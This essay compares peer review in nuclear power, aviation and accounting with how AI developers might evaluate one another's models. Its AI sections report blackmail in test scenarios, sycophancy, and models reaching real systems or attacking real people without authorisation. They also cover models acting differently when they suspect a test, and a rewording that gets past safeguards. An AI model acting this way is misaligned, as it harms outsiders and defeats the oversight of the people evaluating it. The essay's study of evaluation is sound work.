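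The NRC could have compelled the industry to hand over much of this information. Critics worried that an agency and an industry could use the new rule to keep information from the public by agreeing that submissions were voluntary. The majority replied that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. The majority probably read the statute correctly, but its reply does not address the critics' practical worry.

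The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993, and in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) it dropped the test of competitive harm altogether. Commercial information now counts as confidential if its owner normally keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to do the same. Companies can therefore claim the exemption for compulsory submissions as well. A 2016 amendment slightly narrows this protection by letting agencies withhold documents only when they can foresee harm from release, though lower courts have disagreed about how that applies to business information. An AI developer that voluntarily gave CAISI a peer evaluation could probably rely on Exemption 4.

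The exemption does not stop leaks, so a utility would be unwise to assume that INPO's reports will stay confidential. Citizens' groups had obtained INPO's reports on Seabrook by 1990. In December 1993, 16 months after losing in court, Public Citizen published a comparison of INPO's and the NRC's assessments of 56 nuclear facilities. In November 2002, somebody leaked INPO's confidential report on the Davis-Besse plant to the New York Times, according to Schaefer's *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (2002). Seven months later, the chairman of an NRC advisory panel still praised INPO because "your reports don't leak out".

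INPO warned in a memorandum, quoted in the citizens' letter that D'Amato forwarded in 1990, that public or political pressure might push the NRC to follow up INPO's evaluations with regulatory action. A private admission would then become the start of an enforcement case. People living near a plant might see that action as the regulator doing its job.

Because the evaluations are confidential, the public cannot check whether they are any good or whether anyone acts on them. Public Citizen's comparison shows what such a check can find. The group listed five INPO findings about Davis-Besse and argued that the NRC had overlooked three and contradicted two. In a 1994 letter to Senator Metzenbaum, NRC chairman Ivan Selin replied that the two organisations substantially agreed about the plant and that the differences were minor. He had a reasonable case, since one finding concerned small errors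 in measuring workers' radiation doses. But in its review, the NRC also discovered that the supervisor who should have read INPO's report had not done so, and that the same thing had happened at other sites. The NRC might not have noticed this for years if the reports had not been leaked.

### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation tries to make reporting less damaging for individuals as well as companies. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington, D.C., flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what a controller's clearance allowed them to do. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's. United had acted much like the company in the example that repairs a fault and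 tells nobody.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports, because it had technical knowledge and no power to punish anybody. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may phone them for details, and they remove names and other identifying information before adding the report to a public database. The system has received more than two million reports.

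The FAA cannot use these reports for enforcement. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence, provided the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. Pilots who suspect that a controller noticed their mistake therefore have an especially good reason to report it. Reporting becomes more attractive as the chance of discovery rises, as it does in the inequality when q rises.

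The waiver covers only inadvertent violations. It does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that show a pilot is not competent to fly, and a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years cannot use it. These exclusions stop people from breaking the rules on purpose and then avoiding a penalty by filing a form. They also mean that the scheme probably receives the fewest reports about deliberate misconduct, which is the kind people most want to hide.

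Many airlines run their own reporting schemes with the FAA. A committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reads every report and must agree on what to do. Normally, neither the airline nor the FAA punishes the employee who reported unless the report reveals a crime, drug or alcohol abuse, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety. Congress has also let the FAA withhold voluntarily submitted safety information from the public.

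Companies can get similar treatment by disclosing their own violations, but this arrangement failed badly at Southwest Airlines. In March 2007, Southwest told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The programme offered leniency only if the violation had stopped, but Southwest kept flying the planes for several days, with the approval of an FAA supervisor, and later found cracks in six of them. The public learned of the supervisor's approval only because two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. In 2009, Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million.

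Volunteered reports are also poor evidence of how common a problem is. NASA's database can show that a hazard exists, but if reports about fatigue double, pilots may be more tired, or a union may have reminded them to write in.

### Three reasons reviewers miss a fault

Peer review can fail because a company conceals a fault, meaning that somebody knew about it and kept it from the reviewers. It can also fail because the reviewers don't look, for instance when they accept a record without visiting the equipment. Or they may see the evidence but describe a dangerous pattern as a few areas for improvement because they are reluctant to judge a peer. After a scandal, outsiders often assume that the company fooled its reviewers. The distinction between concealment and reviewer failure also applies when AI developers disclose incidents late.

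Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Heavier penalties can deter concealment, but they do little about an evaluator who never asks to see the reactor. Confidentiality may encourage a company to disclose its faults without making its reviewers more willing to criticize it. All of these failures came to light in 2002, at two nuclear companies and an accounting firm.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

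In February 2002, FirstEnergy shut down its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to refuel it and inspect the nozzles through which the control rods enter the reactor vessel. Ideastream Public Media (2002) reported that the company found cracks in five nozzles. On 5 March, workers repairing the nozzles discovered a football-sized hole in the top of the vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed for the purpose, was holding back the high-pressure water. The workers found the hole by chance, according to *Lessons-Learned From Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force's report.

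The plant's staff had seen warning signs for years. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRC's inspectors found evidence of the corrosion had existed by 1998 at the latest, and that the company had missed several chances to recognise it. At the *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting* (2002) in August, an inspector showed a photograph from the 2000 refuelling in which a red mixture of boric acid and rust had run down from the top of the vessel. Workers had also repeatedly had to change clogged air filters.

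Groups of reactor owners had promised the NRC in the late 1990s that plants would inspect the top of the vessel at every refuelling and, if they found more than a cubic inch of boric acid, work out where it came from before restarting. Lew Myers, FirstEnergy's chief operating officer, described this promise at an NRC advisory committee's workshop in June 2003. Davis-Besse did not write it into its procedures. Myers said that the owners' group did not check, and that neither the NRC nor INPO "call[ed] us to task" when they inspected the plant.

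Up to this point, most of the evidence suggests that the company failed to look. The staff knew that nozzles would crack eventually, but they expected older plants to have the problem first because Davis-Besse was fairly new. The NRC called this attitude "complete denial", according to Nuclear Engineering International. In terms of the inequality, the company had persuaded itself that *a* was close to zero.

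NRC staff knew about boric acid on the vessel but did not inspect it either, according to notes from the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002). Neither resident inspector had received training on boric acid, and NRC staff had not watched the company's videos of the vessel. In 2000, the company showed a resident inspector a photograph of the rust and acid, which GAO published in 2004. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response* points out that on the same day in April 2002, the NRC announced that Davis-Besse was one of the country's best-performing plants and reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety.

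INPO had come closer to the underlying problem. George Felgate, an INPO vice president, told the 2003 workshop that its evaluators had identified probably more than half of the organisational weaknesses that led to the damage. The plant made poor use of lessons from other plants, its engineers were not rigorous enough, and its supervisors may have spent too little time watching and coaching staff. But INPO did not consider these weaknesses together, so it never sent FirstEnergy's leaders a "compelling message" that safety was deteriorating. Felgate thought something else would have gone wrong if the vessel had not corroded.

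This was partly a failure of analysis, but it also looks like reluctance to judge. Felgate said INPO needed to discuss safety culture more openly with its members without making them defensive. The reluctance may have been long-standing. According to Selin's letter, when INPO evaluated Davis-Besse in January 1993, it left all five of its findings out of the executive summary, which described only the plant's strengths. INPO did not think any of them was serious enough to include. One finding was that many radiation technicians did not know the lessons of overexposures at other plants. This was an early, minor instance of a weakness that INPO would blame for the corrosion nine years later.

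FirstEnergy hid information from the NRC near the end. In autumn 2001, after cracked nozzles had turned up at other plants of the same design, the NRC drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by 31 December for an inspection. FirstEnergy wanted to run the plant until the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and accepted 16 February, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group. To win the delay, FirstEnergy had misled the NRC about its earlier inspections, in which boric acid had hidden part of the vessel from view. The NRC later fined it more than $5 million. In 2006, the company accepted responsibility for its employees' false statements and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries later convicted two former engineers at the plant.

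FirstEnergy gained about seven weeks of operation, but the plant then stayed shut for two years, at a cost of roughly $600 million. The company could have avoided most of that cost by cleaning and inspecting the vessel properly in 1998 or 2000, when nobody yet had much to hide. By late 2001 it was too late, because the hole had already formed.

INPO responded with its first warning of that urgency since 1997. It told every utility to review the case with its managers, list the unusual equipment behaviour that staff had come to accept, and assess its own safety culture. Tom Murley, a former NRC official, objected that a plant with a bad culture would naturally rate itself well. Felgate answered that teams from several utilities were doing the assessments, that INPO would review every assessment, and that the first ten or so were quite candid. He also described a new warning sign, a rising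 number of significant events, which had preceded serious trouble at other plants.

Dana Powers, a member of the advisory committee, was not convinced. He said INPO had failed as badly as the NRC and the company, and asked what evidence there was that it could correct itself. Felgate accepted that INPO would have to prove that it could, and suggested that the NRC monitor its work. This was an imperfect safeguard, because the NRC had failed at Davis-Besse too, but it was better than asking the public to trust INPO's confidential reports.

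### Tokyo Electric's inspection records

Staff at Tokyo Electric, then Japan's largest nuclear operator, falsified records for more than a decade. In 1989, Kei Sugaoka, an inspector working for General Electric, found cracks in a steam dryer inside a reactor at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. He later said that Tokyo Electric had his team edit the cracks out of the inspection video. Other staff and contractors left cracks out of reports on different reactors, including cracks in the shroud, a large steel cylinder around the core.

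Government inspectors saw very little of this. Japanese law treated these inspections as voluntary checks by the operator, so officials did not normally examine the parts themselves. Even when inspectors attended, staff could deceive them. During leak tests in 1991 and 1992, workers at Fukushima Daiichi secretly pumped air into a reactor's containment building to make it appear more airtight than it was.

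Tokyo Electric was also a founding member of WANO, the international peer review body. WANO keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether its reviewers ever doubted the company's records. Reviewers would have had a hard time disproving those records, because they spend two weeks watching operators and reading paperwork and do not inspect the inside of the reactor with their own cameras.

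Sugaoka exposed the falsification himself by writing to the Japanese government in 2000, after General Electric had laid him off. Officials raised the matter with Tokyo Electric and revealed his name, which was likely to discourage other informants. The inquiry made little progress until General Electric, which had its own records, began to help. In August 2002, the nuclear regulator announced 29 suspected cases of falsification at three power stations. Tokyo Electric's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

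The company's engineers had mostly believed the cracks were harmless, and in many cases they were probably right. But Japan had no clear standard for when a reactor could safely run with a crack, so an engineer who reported one faced a long argument with officials and perhaps an expensive repair to restore the part to its original condition. The rules had made r very high, even for faults that were very unlikely to cause an accident, while the lack of checks kept q low.

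In 2003, Japan made it less risky for operators to report faults and riskier to hide them. It adopted rules for judging which cracks were safe to leave, so that an honest report would not automatically lead to a long shutdown. It also made the operators' own inspections a legal duty and increased the penalties for false records. Even so, Tokyo Electric did not admit until 2007 that staff had falsified data on about 200 occasions between 1977 and 2002, many of which it had not disclosed during the first scandal.

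### When accountants reviewed one another

American accounting firms ran a peer evaluation system for about 25 years before Congress replaced it. The profession set up the system in 1977, while Congress was considering tougher regulation after a run of corporate scandals. A firm that audited public companies had another firm review it every three years. The reviewers read a sample of the firm's audit files and tested whether its procedures for catching mistakes were adequate. A small Public Oversight Board, mostly of people from outside the profession, oversaw the process, but the profession paid for it.

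By the late 1990s, only five firms were large enough to audit most big companies, and they reviewed one another. None of the largest firms ever failed a review. A firm that exposed a rival's bad work might have picked up clients, but the reasons for restraint were evidently stronger. The reviewer would soon face a review by one of the same few firms, and a harsh public report would have helped shareholders who were suing the firm under review.

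The reviews had already missed a large problem. In January 2000, an investigation ordered by the SEC reported that PricewaterhouseCoopers had committed more than 8,000 violations of rules meant to keep auditors independent of their clients. Most involved staff who owned shares in companies the firm audited. When the Public Oversight Board planned to look for similar violations at other large firms, the professional body that financed it refused to pay for the work. INPO's members could in principle refuse to fund INPO's work in the same way, although nothing suggests that they have.

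Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, then discredited the system. People inside Andersen knew that Enron's accounts were risky. In February 2001, a group of its partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Soon afterwards, Andersen removed Carl Bass, one of its accounting experts, from work on Enron after Enron complained about his objections.

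Deloitte & Touche reviewed Andersen later that year. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, and in early January 2002 Andersen announced that Deloitte had given it a favourable report. About a week later, Andersen disclosed that its staff had destroyed many documents about Enron.

Deloitte had not reviewed the Enron audit. Under the profession's rules, a separate committee handled alleged failures that had led to lawsuits, and it considered their implications for a firm's procedures without deciding whether the audit itself was bad. The peer review therefore left out the audits that outsiders had most reason to question. Andersen had hidden things from the public and its own experts' doubts from Enron's shareholders, but the rules on what reviewers examined contributed at least as much to Deloitte's favourable report.

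Neither the peer reviewers nor the Public Oversight Board exposed Enron. Journalists and investors betting against its shares began asking questions in early 2001, and Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned its chairman that August. The SEC opened an inquiry in October, and in November Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits for several years.

In January 2002, the Public Oversight Board voted to disband in protest at the SEC's plan to replace it, which the SEC had made without consulting it. In July, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints its five members, no more than two of whom may be certified accountants. Public companies pay most of the new board's costs, so the audit firms cannot cut off its funding. The board employs its own inspectors, visits the largest firms every year, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public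 companies. Many firms that audit private companies still undergo peer review.

Congress left firms some room to be candid with the new board. The board publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, without naming the clients, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality controls secret for a year. If the firm fixes the problems in that time, the criticisms stay secret permanently. This gives the firm a reason to cooperate and, unlike INPO's confidentiality, sets a deadline for the fixes.

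Some auditors still hid faults under public inspection. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former employees of the board helped people at KPMG get confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. The people at KPMG then improved some of the files before the inspectors saw them. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

But the new inspectors have been much more willing to criticise. In 2024, they found that about 20% of the audits they inspected at the four largest firms lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The share among all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors choose riskier ones. The client's accounts may also have been correct even where the auditor lacked evidence.

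## How AI developers could evaluate one another's systems

AI developers that evaluated each other would first have to settle which systems the reviewers may see. In accounting, for example, Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review without looking at the Enron audit, because the profession's rules excluded that audit from review.

No AI developer has yet gone through anything as thorough as an INPO evaluation. A full evaluation of an AI developer would have about eight steps, and developers, governments or outside evaluators have already tried most of them separately. The table assumes that an industry body runs the evaluation with its own permanent staff and borrows testers from a rival developer. It shows where those testers would help and what the body should keep from them.

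| Step | What a rival does better than an outsider | What the rival should not see |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the scope | Guesses which internal models the developer has | Launch dates and unannounced products |
| Granting access | Knows how much access a test really needs | Model weights, training data, large amounts of raw reasoning |
| Building the test set-up | Has built similar ones and seen them break | Customer data and the developer's own agent software |
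| Drawing out full ability | Knows how to get the most from a similar model | How the developer trained the ability |
| Testing safeguards | Starts with attacks that worked on its own models | The exact settings of the filters |
| Reviewing the organisation | Knows what a rushed launch looks like from inside | Computing budgets, prices and strategy |
| Reporting | Can tell a serious fault from a trivial one | Findings from parts of the review it took no part in |
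| Retesting | Can tell a real fix from a patch for the reported cases | How the fix works, unless the developer agrees |

### Scope and access

The developer and the body first agree in writing which models the evaluation covers, which risks it examines and what result would count as bad. They should define a bad result before anyone runs a test, because afterwards the developer will have a reason to argue that a bad result is acceptable. The list of models matters most, because developers often use new models internally before releasing them, and a list of public products can leave out a developer's most capable system. A rival's engineers will know to ask about unreleased models, because their own company probably has them too.

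Evaluators can have different levels of access to another developer's system. The most limited is the public interface, through which customers' software sends requests to a model and receives answers. A refusal there can hide what the model is able to do, so evaluators need a version without the usual filters and refusals to test for dangerous capabilities. For some tests, they also need the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which developers often hide or shorten. The deepest level is access to the company's internal records, such as training logs and minutes of meetings about releases.

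Sharing some of this material with a competitor is risky because the competitor could train its own model on the answers and the reasoning. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used a similar arrangement in 2026 when both investigated a test that had gone wrong. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). In a peer evaluation, the body's permanent staff could read the full transcripts, and the rival's testers could read the redacted ones.

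### Running the tests

The testers then build an environment for the model to work in. To find out whether an agent exceeds its permissions, they might simulate a company with email accounts, files and passwords that the agent is not authorised to use. Mistakes in building the environment can affect people outside the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and an error in an outside organisation's test environment let them reach the internet. Someone who did not build the environment should therefore check that it is cut off from outside systems before a model runs in it without safeguards.

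Next, the testers look for the limit of what the model can do. Suppose it completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will most likely see it fail and may conclude that the model is safe. One who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Better instructions and tools can raise the success rate, and developers' engineers spend much of their time finding such improvements for their own models.

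This is probably a peer's biggest advantage over an outside auditor, but it is also where a peer's motives are most suspect. A developer gains if a competitor's model looks dangerous, yet it may be lenient if that competitor will test the developer's models next, as the big accounting firms apparently were with one another. The body's own staff should therefore decide what the results mean.

For the safeguard tests, the developer switches the filters and refusals back on. A trick that gets past one company's defences often works on another's, so a peer that finds a weakness in another company's model may also learn something about its own. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models were most vulnerable when a tester reworded a harmful request as a question about the past. The same rewording worked much more consistently on two of OpenAI's own models. Testers should tell the developer about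 a working bypass at once and leave the details out of anything circulated among members.

### Reviewing the company, reporting and retesting

To review the company, the evaluators interview staff, read the records of a few recent releases and ask what happened when the safety team objected. An evaluator who has been through a launch at a rival will know to ask whether the team had to fit a week of testing into two days. But the same records may show when the next model is due and how much computing power the company is using for it, and competition law limits what rivals may tell each other about prices and future products. So the permanent evaluators would probably have to read the records and leave the visiting peers narrower subjects, such as how the company monitors its agents.

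The developer should be able to correct factual errors before the report is final, but not soften its conclusions, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. This limit is hard to maintain in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed editorial independence for outside evaluators in September 2026, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October they were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

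Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Another person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that the information they consider crucial secrets can overlap with the information a reader needs to judge the risk. INPO largely avoids disputes over redactions because it publishes nothing about individual plants.

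Finally, the testers check whether the developer's fix worked. They need new test cases, because a developer can train a model to pass the old ones. They also need many of them, because a model that passes all of 100 tests could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 3%. At that rate, it would fail 30,000 times in a million such tasks. The testers need to check again after each major update. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true.

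### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI tested the same two Claude models. Both companies used the public interface, and each relaxed some safety filters that would have interfered with the other's tests. Neither company tested the other's unreleased models or reviewed its management.

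Anthropic had an AI agent, a version of Claude without the usual refusals, do most of the work. It played the user in thousands of conversations, many of them 32 turns long. Another copy of Claude scored them, usually without being told which model was being tested. Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned". On most of the tests, o3 did about as well as Anthropic's best models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with clearly harmful requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks, and often a simple direct request was enough. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. In fictional scenarios that tempted a model to blackmail somebody, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

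In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models refused as many as 70% of the factual questions that models had to answer from memory, while o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more things up. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, and somewhat worse at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios that gave a model a reason to deceive, 100 times each, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

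Both companies warned against exact comparisons, mostly because each used testing tools it had built for its own models. Anthropic's software gave tool-use instructions in a format unfamiliar to GPT-4o and o3, and they made clear mistakes with it in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, which did not work with its software, and any test that relied on a model's private reasoning. OpenAI could read and quote Claude's reasoning, but it had designed almost all of its 13 scenarios to catch its own smaller models.

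OpenAI's automatic grader also often marked careful refusals as failures, and it did so more for the Claude models than for OpenAI's own. After reading many of the answers by hand, OpenAI concluded that the grader caused most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on one safeguard test. A less scrupulous competitor could have published the raw scores, which overstated the gap.

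An outside evaluator with the same access could have done most of this. The two companies added internal tests, some of them unpublished, and the skill to interpret the results. Bowman and colleagues thought that releasing such tests openly might spread the benefit more efficiently. They expected closely coordinated exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work because they take so much organising.

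iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Researchers at both companies still said they wanted more joint testing.

A year later, the companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), which cites an article in The Information. Neither company would keep the other's data from the tests. This addresses the complaint behind the 2025 dispute, but it could make retesting harder if the testers have no old transcripts to compare with the new ones. The deal would cover only models that customers can already use, so the tests would find faults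 after release. Elon Musk has also called for developers to test one another's models.

### How much an evaluator takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels grade the audit rather than the company's safety, so an audit at a high level could conclude that the company is dangerous.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level one as a baseline for frontier AI generally, with the auditor mainly examining a particular system. Level two is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At this level, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's own claims and considers risks across the whole organisation.

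The 2025 exchange would reach level one at best, since each company saw only what the other's public interface returned. A peer evaluation with all eight steps might reach level two. Peers would probably help less with the top levels, where the auditor must establish that the company has hidden nothing important. A rival's engineers would know better than most people where to look, but the company would have more reason to keep them out.

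### Whether developers act on outside findings

A reliable finding does little good if the developer ignores it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence that developers act on outside findings. They collected 449 reports released since March 2023 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and extracted 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that indicated a possible safety hazard by the developers' own published standards, and 179 met stricter criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate change and attributing it to the finding.

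Developers may have acted on some of the 154 warnings by fixing a fault quietly, or by correcting it in the next model without crediting anyone, since they have little reason to advertise an outsider's criticism. The share of findings that led to nothing could therefore be well below 86%. But outsiders cannot tell whether a fault was fixed quietly or not at all, so they cannot learn which evaluations are worth doing. Governments did not clearly make up for the lack of visible response by developers. The Belfer Center study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

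INPO's members must reply in writing to every area for improvement, and the next evaluation team checks what they did. An AI body could easily copy that rule. It could also publish the share of findings each member had resolved, while keeping the findings themselves confidential.

### How well the nuclear comparison holds

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power, where they think industry consortia have been key to improving safety. They argue that voluntary schemes could also be important in AI, because these schemes use developers' expertise and resources. They do not expect such schemes to work on their own, and two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators.

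Others think the nuclear comparison is misleading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it, many of them about weapons, and sets out the common objections. Critics say that AI has many more uses than nuclear weapons, is harder to detect and changes quickly, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because learning that a nuclear policy would not suit AI is itself informative. That is a good reason to check each condition that INPO's arrangement relied on.

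AI developers come fairly close to sharing a reputation, and David Victor points out in the L.A. Times that a few companies control most of the frontier market, so a small group could cover most of it. But a developer can also gain from a competitor's embarrassment, because a business that loses faith in one AI model can often switch to another within days. Shared reputation was also not enough to make the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme work.

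Nuclear plant technology is stable enough that the lesson from the blocked drainage at the Brunswick plant would have been just as useful to another plant ten years later, but a finding about an AI model may be obsolete within months. Victor accepts that the analysis of risks would have to change with the technology, and he suggests that open-source models might need different treatment from closed ones. That distinction is sensible because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Management habits change more slowly than the technology, so the review of the organisation should stay useful for longer than the test scores.

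Nuclear operators all count scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) and agree on what one is, but AI developers have no comparable measure. Bowman and colleagues said the absolute scores from their main test were not meaningful because they depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 prompts. A peer evaluation body could standardise its tests, but developers would soon train their models to pass them. Counting serious incidents would be closer to counting scrams, but it would work only if developers reported incidents promptly, which they do not always do.

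**Know-how that members can share.** A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so developers may be reluctant to share it. Reuters found developers worried that outside evaluators might carry secrets to a rival. They were discussing having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. They would presumably worry more about a competitor's staff. Attack techniques, test environments and accounts of incidents should be easier to share, and Anthropic has already published some of its tests.

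Nuclear utilities lend INPO much of its technical staff, but Victor expects an AI body to have to hire its own. It could hire fewer people if AI did some of the testing. In 2025, one of Anthropic's automated auditors finished an investigation in about half an hour, and Anthropic ran it 50 times on each model. People still have to design the tests and read the results, as OpenAI's trouble with its grader showed.

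American AI most clearly lacks a regulator to back up a peer evaluation body. Victor distinguishes between learning about new risks, which INPO does for nuclear power, and imposing binding rules and penalties, which the NRC does. Because he doubts that the government can still intervene credibly, he thinks the big developers will have to build a consortium themselves, starting with those working in the United States.

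Victor may be right that nobody else will do it. But the Peach Bottom case suggests that without a regulator, the body would be much better at finding faults than at getting members to fix them. Victor also criticises Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators because they would lack independence, but a body that the same companies fund and govern would share some of that problem.

### When a model recognises a test

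A visiting team was unlikely to catch the operators asleep at Peach Bottom because people, unlike valves, behave differently when an inspector is watching. AI models can too, because they sometimes detect that they are in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a study of how well models can do this, points out that test results can mislead in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects somebody to check, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

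In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing what models could do in a cyberattack, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported that the model had treated its targets as simulated and often gave invalid reasons for thinking so. In reconstructions of the incident, it frequently attacked even in situations where it would say, if researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

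The institute then put eight recent models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60% of runs, while two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in less than 1%. The newer models also suspected much more often that the scenario was a test of their behaviour, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or just better at spotting tests.

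If a model often suspects that it is being tested, test results can greatly understate how often it would attack in real use. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and it suspects nine tests in ten. If it attacks in 10% of the cases where it suspects nothing, evaluators will see attacks in only 1% of their runs. In real use, where it has less reason to be suspicious, the rate could be close to 10%.

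Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This advice is hard to dispute after July, when a model's reasoning described real people as simulated.

Other evidence on how much recognizing a test matters is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of those where it did not. Recognition may not have caused the whole gap, because an obviously dangerous scene could make a model both suspicious and careful. The study found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one episode the model suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to go ahead, and did so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*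 (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of tests changed its behaviour. It also cites one on open models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested made little difference to their answers.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that evaluators should narrow their safety claims once they know that a model behaves differently under test. For example, they might report that a model rarely deceives users in scenarios it takes to be real, rather than that it rarely deceives users in general. More realistic tests would also help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) described scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. Keeping tests this realistic will be difficult. In UK AISI's later cyber scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that its tool results were fake.

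A peer evaluation body might build more realistic tests than an outside auditor could, because its members have extensive records of how people use their models. A rival's engineers would also know to ask whether the developer had trained its model on material about safety tests. A model may learn from such material to behave well under test without ever mentioning a test in its reasoning, so evaluators would have to search the training data as well as read the reasoning. Because a developer would be very reluctant to show that data to a competitor, the body's permanent staff would have to do the search, and they would need recent experience of training a frontier model to know what to look for.

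## What AI developers disclose and withhold

Even when rival engineers know exactly what to ask, they depend on the developer to answer honestly. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their own systems had acted against outsiders, including some that nobody else was likely to discover. They were often slow to disclose them. The table uses US dates, so dates in Australian accounts are sometimes a day later.

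| | Australian health portal (OpenAI) | Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | False police tip (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June | 8–13 July | July |
| First internal sign | None known before August | Late May | Not public |
| Company recognises what happened | 11 August | 20 July | Within about two months |
| Company tells those affected | 9 September | By 21 July | About two months after the tip |
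| Publication | 23 September | 16 July, then 21 July | 9 October |
| Who made it public | The Australian government | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic |

### The agent in the Australian health portal

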